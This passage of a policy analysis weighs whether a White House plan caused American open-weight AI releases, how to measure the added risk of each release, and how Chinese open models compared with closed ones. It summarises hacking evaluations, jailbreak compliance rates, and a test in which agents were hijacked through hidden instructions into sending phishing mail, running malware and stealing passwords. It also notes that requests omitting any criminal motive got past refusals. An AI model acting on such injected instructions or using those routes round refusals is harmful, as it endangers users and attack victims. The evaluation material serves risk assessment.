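But the company's own explanations concern China and the market. When it announced the new direction, Laskin described DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as a wake-up call. He argued in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) that a customer can only really own intelligence if it is open. Marshall describes the commercial opportunity: many American companies were already adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, and Reflection claimed that Beam could finish a task with far less computing. Neither Forlini nor Marshall reports that the company credited the plan.

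Reflection's money came overwhelmingly from private sources. Forlini lists a $6.3 billion computing deal with SpaceX and a $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius. Together they are worth nearly fifty times Ai2's award. Laskin put Reflection's valuation at $25 billion in April 2026, a month before the two federal agreements.

Still, the most believable way the plan could have produced an American model is by making investors more willing to fund open-model companies. A backer deciding in the autumn of 2025 would have had two worries about such a company, that Washington might restrict its product and that nobody would pay for something it gave away. Reflection was still setting a price for its own hosted service when Beam came out. The plan eased the first worry. It may also have eased the second by calling for wider use of open models, since federal agencies and laboratories are the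 sort of customers that want to run models on their own machines. This explanation is hard to check because it depends on what investors were thinking.

If the plan had made capital much easier to find, though, one would expect several companies like Reflection. Forlini could name only Thinking Machines as a close Western equivalent. Smaller labs can't sign billion-dollar contracts for chips, and the market for computing power that the plan recommended has not appeared.

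### Amazon responded to its customers

Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, on 1 December 2026. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes Peter DeSantis, who runs the company's work on advanced AI, explaining why. He said customers increasingly wanted open weights so that they could run a model on their own hardware or train it on their own data. For the work most of them do, they had only a handful of models to choose from, mainly from Chinese companies, and they worried about security, new regulations and whether the supply would last. They asked Amazon for a competitive alternative. Amazon (2026) likewise presented the open weights as a response to customers who wanted control over their AI.

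Amazon benefits in the same way as Nvidia. It already charged customers for computing when they ran other developers' open models on its cloud. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, and that the biggest speed claims for it depend on those chips. Customers can run Ergo elsewhere, but it is easiest to run well on Amazon's cloud. Because that cloud also sells Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, giving away Ergo puts less of Amazon's income at risk than a similar release would for OpenAI.

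The plan came more than sixteen months earlier, which is plenty of time to train a model in response to it. But the customers DeSantis described would have had the same worries without it. He did not say which regulations they feared. If they feared rules against Chinese models, the government may have helped American open-weight models more by making Chinese ones look risky than by praising American ones.

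### What other developers did

The plan was addressed to every American AI company, and they responded very differently. Anthropic kept its Claude models closed. Google had been releasing small open models called Gemma since February 2024 and kept its larger Gemini models closed both before and after the plan. A company's business predicts its behaviour better than the plan does. Companies that make their money by selling access to the best models released few or no open models near their best, while sellers of chips and cloud computing released models more freely.

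Developers abroad also published large open models without White House encouragement, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek in China. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion weights. Kitson described it as a challenge to Chinese dominance of open models, and American companies gave much the same reason for their own releases.

The timing of the releases gives some support to the idea that the plan caused them. Most of the large American open models arrived between July and December 2026, and a company that responded to the White House's call in mid-2025 might well have needed a year or more to hire people, rent chips and train a model. But pressure from Chinese models kept growing over the same months, so competition from China could also explain the timing. The dates can't separate the two explanations, so the reasons behind each release matter more.

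How American open models ranked in late 2026 is more informative. The White House had asked for leading American open models, but Forlini wrote in October 2026 that China was dominating the competition. On OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models, the most used American open model was Nvidia's Nemotron, in sixth place, followed by gpt-oss in nineteenth. By the companies' own published scores, neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matched the top Chinese models on a standard test of agents. Ergo came closer, but in Amazon's own figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on eight of nine public tests.

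Anthropic and OpenAI already had closed models that beat every open model, Chinese or American, on most of the tests in Amazon's comparison. Publishing the weights of one of those models would have immediately given the United States the leading open model, as the White House wanted. No company did so, because the weights were worth too much. The White House's endorsement offered companies nothing in exchange for giving up their most valuable product, so it is not surprising that they kept the weights private.

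### A judgement on each release

| Release | Weights published | Would it have happened anyway? | What the plan probably did |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | almost certainly | legitimised it, and perhaps moved the date by days or weeks |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | November 2025 | almost certainly | legitimised it |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 2026 | almost certainly | legitimised it at most |
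| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | very likely | legitimised it at most |
| Glimmer and Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 10 August and 15 October 2026 | very likely | legitimised them |
| Beam (Reflection) | 16 October 2026 | probably, but perhaps later or smaller | may have hastened it |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | very likely | legitimised it, with a small chance that it hastened it |

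These judgements concern private decisions, so a leaked email could overturn any of them. The judgement on gpt-oss is the most certain, because OpenAI publicly committed to the release before the plan came out and would have released the model by then if not for a safety delay. The judgement on Beam is the least certain. If Reflection's investors said they invested because of the White House's support, Beam would count as a case of causation.

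Even then, the plan would have added less to what people could download than it might seem, because Beam scored about the same in Reflection's own tests as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that Z.ai had released in July.

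## How can the added risk of one more open model be measured?

Measuring the risk that one more open model adds means comparing a world with the model to a world without it. For example, someone who wanted a capable model for a crime probably gained little from Beam because GLM-5.2 was already available, however dangerous either model was on its own.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the best-known method for making this comparison. They adapted it from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. The method covers deliberate misuse and has six steps, which they tried out on software that automatically finds security flaws in other software:

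1. Name the threat. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding flaws and writing malware are different activities that need separate analysis. The analyst also has to say who the attacker is, since a lone hacker has far fewer resources than a state.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Attackers had automated tools for finding flaws long before language models, and some of those tools were free.
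3. List the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, scan their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given everything in steps 2 and 3. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with open models.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new. Defenders can run the same models on their own systems, which they can usually see into better than an attacker can.
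6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. In this case, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and would invest in using them.

They concluded that the added risk was low. That conclusion is a poor guide to the risk in 2026, because the models of early 2024 were far weaker at hacking than today's. The sixth step still shows which assumptions to check again.

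Kapoor and colleagues followed the same steps for fake sexual images of real people and reached the opposite conclusion, judging the added risk considerable. Abusers had made such images with Photoshop for years, but a fine-tuned open model let an unskilled person make them of anyone. The models ran on ordinary phones and laptops, and people had already used them to hurt real victims. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models, but still worth acting against versions tailored for abuse. The image models added more risk than far more capable language models because they gave abusers an ability they had lacked.

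Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to grade seven earlier studies of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. For example, researchers had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pandemic viruses, but the same information was already on the internet. On their own, the six studies couldn't show that open models had increased the danger, though this didn't make them wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the extra risk of open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as unclear.

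The result of step 4 depends heavily on the baseline, which is what the analyst compares the new model with. Bateman and colleagues agreed in 2024 that developers should weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, but left open how to choose a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two options. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

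OpenAI assessed gpt-oss against a post-AI baseline, one that includes existing AI models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then compared it with existing open models and with OpenAI's closed o3. In biology, they found that it added minimal risk over the open models. They had not fine-tuned those other open models for harm, so they underestimated the capabilities already available to an attacker and, if anything, overstated the risk gpt-oss added. The added risk would probably have been considerably larger against a baseline of web search alone.

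### A formula for lead time

The framework organises the evidence but doesn't produce a number. For the narrower question of what the plan added, a simple formula helps. Suppose that an American open model reaches some hazardous capability at time A, and that the best other open model reaches it at time B. The American release adds risk only in the months between, because after B anyone could have used the other model instead. So:

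added exposure = P × max(0, B − A) × H

Here H is the expected harm for each month that the capability is openly available, and P is the probability that the plan caused the release. The middle term equals B − A if the American model came first, and zero otherwise.

In an invented example, the American model has a two-month lead over the foreign one, open access does one unit of harm a month, and there is a 20% chance that the plan caused the release. The added exposure is 0.2 × 2 × 1, or 0.4 units, where a unit could be any harm worth counting, such as a hundred successful ransomware attacks. If the foreign model came first, the added exposure is zero, no matter how dangerous the capability is or how clearly the plan caused the release.

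The dates should refer to what an attacker can get out of a model after removing its refusals and fine-tuning it, rather than to how it behaves when first downloaded. They will also be uncertain, and averaging them before applying the formula is a mistake. If the foreign model is equally likely to arrive four months before or four months after the American one, the American model's average lead is zero. But a negative lead counts as zero in the formula, so the expected lead is half of four months, or two months, and the added exposure is again 0.4 units.

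P also needs care, because the plan may only have hastened a release. In that case, counting stops at B or on the day the company would have published anyway, whichever comes first. If the plan brought a release forward by two weeks, it added at most two weeks of exposure, even if no rival appeared for a year.

H is by far the hardest number to estimate. It covers only the harm that attackers could not have done with closed models and other tools, minus whatever defenders prevent, so most of Kapoor and colleagues' framework deals with it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate it, in which the analyst breaks an attack into parts, estimates a baseline number for each part without AI, and then estimates how much AI adds. The baseline numbers come from historical rates, incident reports and expert judgement. This is feasible for fraud or ransomware,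 which are common, but there is almost no history of man-made pandemics, so an estimate for one would be little better than a guess.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every attacker can switch to the other model on the day it appears. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which develops a fuller mathematical model of release decisions, separates the gap between release dates from the time a given group needs to find an adequate substitute. A state agency might find one within days, perhaps by getting around the safeguards on a closed model. A criminal with only a laptop cannot run a model that needs 16 GPUs.

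A small model can therefore add risk even when a larger foreign one came first. Suppose a Chinese model with the hazardous capability has been out for two months but needs a cluster, while the new American model runs on a laptop, and no other laptop-sized model will match it for six months. Attackers who have a cluster gain nothing from the American model. If everyone else would do 0.3 units of harm a month with it, the added exposure is 0.2 × 6 × 0.3, or 0.36 units, almost as much as in the first example. The figure would be lower if attackers could rent access to the Chinese model from a company that didn't screen its customers.

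Better tools have a similar effect. A developer that publishes clear instructions, fine-tuning software and a ready-made program for running the model as an agent saves work for attackers as well as honest users. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions that must hold if a second risky model is to add no misuse risk. Attackers must know about the first model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, because models have different strengths. They were writing about companies that relax their safeguards, but the conditions apply equally to published weights. A famous American release could break the first condition by attracting attackers who did not know about the earlier model.

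Greater trust in American models probably matters more for accidents than for crime. A thief has little reason to care where a model was made, but a hospital that would never install a Chinese model might install an American one. Williams and colleagues point out that accidents, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of people exposed. A second model with the same flaws therefore does extra harm if it brings in new users, even though the first was already available. If a hospital uses an American model to replace a less reliable Chinese one, the harm falls. The formula can't show this reduction because it never gives a result below zero.

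Safeguards affect these dates. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model may reach the hazardous capability later or never, which delays A. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests barely delays A because that training is easy to undo. Weak safeguards on the American model matter little if an equally capable rival model has none, but they matter a great deal if the rival's safeguards are hard to remove.

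### Small additions that accumulate

Capabilities usually improve gradually, so each release in a series can add a little risk without standing out. Suppose each new open model raises monthly harm by 3% compared with the one before. A reviewer who allows increases of up to 5% will approve every model, and after 24 releases monthly harm will have doubled. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of compounding.

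A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can get any increase in risk past such a test by splitting it into smaller steps. The total risk also rises faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, though no single company's increase looks alarming.

Counting releases one at a time can also hide the effect of a policy. Suppose one American company publishes a model with the hazardous capability in January, another follows two weeks later, and the first foreign equivalent arrives in July. Removing only the first release would delay the capability by two weeks, and removing only the second would not delay it at all, so together the two seem to account for two weeks. But if the plan caused both, it gave attackers six extra months. To judge the plan, one has to estimate when attackers would have got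 the capability without any of the releases it caused.

Williams and colleagues describe a legal parallel in which a worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without working at that mine. Some courts would still hold all five operators liable.

### Does the first release excuse all the others?

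The most serious objection to measuring marginal risk is that once one developer has published a dangerous model, every similar release afterwards scores close to zero. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen companies with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account in some way. Meta's 2025 framework went furthest, classifying a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without it. Under that rule, two equally dangerous models could both be rated below critical, because either one would be enough to enable the catastrophe.

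*marginal risk is bs* criticizes this reasoning with the example of a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct would not become acceptable if a second laboratory turned out to be just as careless. And if every company justifies its conduct by what its rivals have done, the least careful one sets the standard for all. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open-weight releases only against earlier ones.

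This argument about what companies should be allowed to do is convincing, but it doesn't show that the measurement is wrong. If thousands of people already have a Chinese model with the same capability, withholding an American one protects hardly anybody and denies researchers and defenders any benefit it would have brought. Kapoor and colleagues didn't offer their framework as a complete rule for release decisions. They noted that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

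One reader replied to the LessWrong post with a calculation that shows how different the answers to the two questions can be. In it, three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is about 89%, compared with about 86% if there were only two developers. The third developer therefore adds less than three percentage points to a risk that nobody should accept. The post's author agreed that harms can overlap and corrected the original argument, which had assumed that each developer's share would be much larger.

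The small added risk of one more model is the right measure for judging whether the plan made things worse. Judging whether open releases in general have gone too far requires the total risk, measured against a fixed baseline. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trade-off in choosing the baseline. A developer that keeps a fixed standard may fall behind less careful rivals, while a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep".

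OpenAI tried to compromise in its 2025 safety framework. The framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. A company can meet the last condition with a closed model, but hardly with an open one, because users can remove its safeguards.

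Tse and colleagues propose testing open models more heavily the closer they come to the best closed ones, with only light checks for models far behind. They also want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated gains call for a stricter threshold. This review is essential because the best closed models keep improving too, so an open model well behind them in late 2026 may still be more dangerous than the best closed model of 2024.

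## What had Chinese open models already made available?

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, anyone could already download a Chinese model that did better on most general tests, though the Chinese models that CAISI tested were worse at hacking. By the summer of 2026 the best open models came from China, and they trailed the best closed models at hacking by roughly four to seven months. There is much less evidence about biology.

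These models supply the rival's release date in the lead-time formula, because the best open alternative to an American model was nearly always Chinese.

### The open models of August 2025

Three Chinese companies had already released large open-weight models when gpt-oss appeared. DeepSeek published R1-0528, an update to R1, on 28 May. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July. Alibaba released a new version of Qwen3, with 235 billion weights, on 25 July, two days after the White House published the plan.

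Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score. gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, R1-0528 142.2 and the new Qwen3 145.8, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5 scored 150.0. The margin of error for gpt-oss-120b runs from 135 to 148, so the 1.4-point gap between it and R1-0528 could be due to measurement error. The scores don't suggest that gpt-oss-120b was ahead of the open models already available.

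CAISI's results on hacking show a different pattern. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in tests that CAISI published in December 2025. It includes Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November.

| Test | What it covers | gpt-oss | R1-0528 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 71.2 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
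| SMT 2025 | advanced school mathematics | 82.3 | 87.6 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 42.6 | 44.6 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| CVE-Bench | attacking known software flaws | 42.2 | 36.0 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | hacking-competition puzzles | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

R1-0528 scored higher than gpt-oss on all four general tests shown and on two others that CAISI ran, but lower on both hacking tests, CVE-Bench and Cybench. DeepSeek's next model, V3.1, also scored lower than gpt-oss on both hacking tests. Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months after gpt-oss, scored higher on CVE-Bench but still lower on Cybench.

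This is the best evidence that an American open release in 2025 gave people something they could not get from a Chinese one, but it is far from conclusive. CAISI's table leaves out Qwen3 and the July version of Kimi K2, either of which might have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's models. The six-point lead over R1-0528 on CVE-Bench could also be partly luck, although the 14-point lead on Cybench is harder to attribute to luck.

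R1-0528 has 671 billion weights and needs a server with several GPUs, while gpt-oss-120b runs on a single GPU. Somebody with only one GPU therefore had fewer alternatives than the table suggests. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the best closed models within a year.

### The leading open models of 2026

Chinese companies released much stronger models in 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 16 June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

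It held that position for about six weeks. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that K3 ranked third among all models, open or closed, on an index of general ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Xinhua is China's state news agency, but the ranking comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

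Moonshot has since extended its lead over other open developers. In November it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) described as the world's largest open model. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a ranking of open-weight models, gave these scores that month:

| Model | Developer | Country | Score |
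|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 |
| Beam | Reflection | United States | 18 |

The top Chinese and American open models are nearly level, except for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well ahead of the rest. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put it at least 11 points behind the top closed models.

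Scores from different months aren't comparable. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and 44 in June, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The score presumably fell because Artificial Analysis had switched to harder tests.

Chinese models have also become cheap for their ability. In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar results. By April 2026 the comparison had mostly reversed. CAISI found only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, that was about as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro and didn't cost far more. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, costing from 53% less to 41% more. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $3.48 per million output tokens. Moonshot priced K3 at about a third of what Anthropic charged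 for Claude Fable 5.

### AISI's hacking tests

A low price and a high general score don't show how much a model would help an attacker. The most direct public evidence of that comes from a July 2026 AISI study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open models AISI considered likely to be best at hacking. For each, AISI looked for the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

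In the first part of the study, the models attempted 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technically minded person with little security experience could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

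At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. AISI had picked the 70 tasks from a suite of 96 so it could compare the results with older ones. When it ran the full suite with a much larger token limit, each open model still matched the same closed models.

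The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack alone. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones", and gave the model a foothold inside it. A complete attack from there requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the best closed models even at release. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, outside AISI's main result of four to seven months.

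AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag appears to have shortened.

The open models were also much cheaper to run:

| Model | Full run of the network attack | Compared with | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | Opus 4.6 | about $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | Opus 4.5 | about $85 |

AISI compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

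AISI acknowledges several limits to its study. It did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. It has only a few simulated networks, which have no security staff or defensive software, and it doesn't penalise models for setting off alarms. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The study also covers only hacking.

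Measuring the lag in months can understate how far ahead closed models are. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. In June, GLM-5.2 resembled a closed model from four months earlier, before those jumps. Defenders can't infer from that lag how long open models will take to make the same jumps.

### The test of Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3

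AISI said in its study that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis once Moonshot had published the weights, but it does not appear to have released that test. It did release a smaller assessment with CAISI, dated 23 July, four days before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two bodies could run. They used the simulated network and a public test called ExploitBench, but not the 70 narrow tasks.

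On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American closed models. K3 completed the entire attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help if somebody directed it and gave it initial access. Anyone with enough computing power has been able to run K3 since 27 July.

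ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome, and scores how close they get to a working attack on each. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved it, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

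Z.ai then released GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* notes that on 16 October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model at hacking, at about the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

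In the other finding, from 29 October, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The victim would have had to click only once. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code for a fix before the update reaches users, so anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix has a short time to attack people still running the old version.

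If an American company now published a model with the same skill, it would give little additional help to attackers who can run a model as large as GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Capability lag is the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on a given test. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag in general ability at about three months. In May 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. CAISI has estimated longer lags.

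| Measured by | Open models | Skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best available, October 2025 | general | 3 |
| Epoch AI | best available, January to May 2026 | general | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 |
| AISI | releases from January to September 2025 | hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | hacking | 4 to 7 |
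| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6 to 7 |

CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task that together best explain the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds. CAISI measures the lag by checking when an American model first reached V4 Pro's level. GPT-5 had done so about eight months earlier.

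The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intended it. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

CAISI found the same problem with DeepSeek's claims. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier, but CAISI, which had committed to its list of tests in advance, found a lag of eight months. The choice of test can make a large difference, as GLM-5.2's scores show. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Part of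 the reason is that GPQA is now so easy that it no longer separates good models from very good ones.

CAISI and AISI used different tests, and both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking, at least on narrow tasks. This makes the estimate of a four-month lag fairly solid for that model and those skills. It is much less clear whether the lag is still shrinking. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months is longer than AISI's best figure from July, but the two organisations test different things, so comparing their estimates doesn't establish a trend.

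### Level with other open models, or with closed ones?

The lag between closed and open models shows how long defenders have to prepare before criminals can run an equally capable system without safeguards. The risk added by another American open model depends on how much more capable it is than the open models already available.

If an American company released the weights of a model equal to the best closed ones, defenders would immediately lose roughly half a year of preparation time, whereas they would lose almost none from another model at GLM-5.3's level. Attackers can already try to use the closed models, but they have to get past the safeguards.

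A model can also lead another on general tests without leading it in dangerous skills. K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, but on the simulated network it got little more than half as far as the best closed models. In 2025, gpt-oss trailed R1-0528 in science and mathematics but beat it at hacking. Anyone estimating when a rival matched an American model therefore has to do so separately for each dangerous skill.

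One possible reason for K3's uneven profile is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weak results at hacking. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from American closed models, K3 would have learned from plenty of good code and mathematics but few working attacks, since the safeguards on closed models block many requests for attacks. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, American safeguards may stop some attackers directly and also delay hacking skills in Chinese open models until the Chinese developers train those skills themselves.

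### How often the models complied with harmful requests

In September 2025 CAISI also tested how three DeepSeek models and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) responded to overtly malicious requests. It combined the requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to keep a model from refusing. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests and the American models to 8%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar figures for requests that included phishing and malware, with 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models.

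The American figure combines gpt-oss with three closed models, so it doesn't show how much more compliant DeepSeek's model was than an American open one. The gap in compliance matters mainly for casual misuse, because anyone willing to look can find a version of gpt-oss that no longer refuses harmful requests.

CAISI also tested for a weakness that matters more to honest users, by giving software agents ordinary office work and hiding malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

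The Commerce Department had a stake in these results. The plan called for CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the report as evidence that "American AI dominates". CAISI's later reports are less one-sided. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and that it resisted new attacks better than other open models did, though not as well as American closed models.

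GLM-5.2 also refused most of the 30 malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it helped with all ten ExploitBench tasks used to test its refusals, none of which mentioned a crime. An attacker who leaves out the motive can therefore get help without a jailbreak.

In that assessment, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on, and the Chinese models as they would run on a user's own hardware, with no filters added. This fairly compares what users of each encounter, but it measures the difference between closed and open models as much as the difference between American and Chinese ones.

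### Who was using Chinese models

A Chinese model is a better substitute for an American one if people already know and use it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models, mostly from Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, almost exactly when the White House published the plan. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

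Developers had also come to build mostly on Chinese models, which were the basis for 70% of new derivative models (fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions) in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. On OpenRouter, the Chinese share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that by July 2026, among all models there, open and closed, the five most used were Chinese and open-weight.

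Scientists show the same preference. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers that used a single family of models and found Alibaba's Qwen in 22% of them and gpt-oss in 0.7%.

Download figures, however, are a poor guide to the spread of dangerous capabilities. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which are far smaller than the models AISI tested for hacking. Automated software tests download small models repeatedly, which inflates their download counts. A hosting company may download a huge model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and an attacker needs only one copy.

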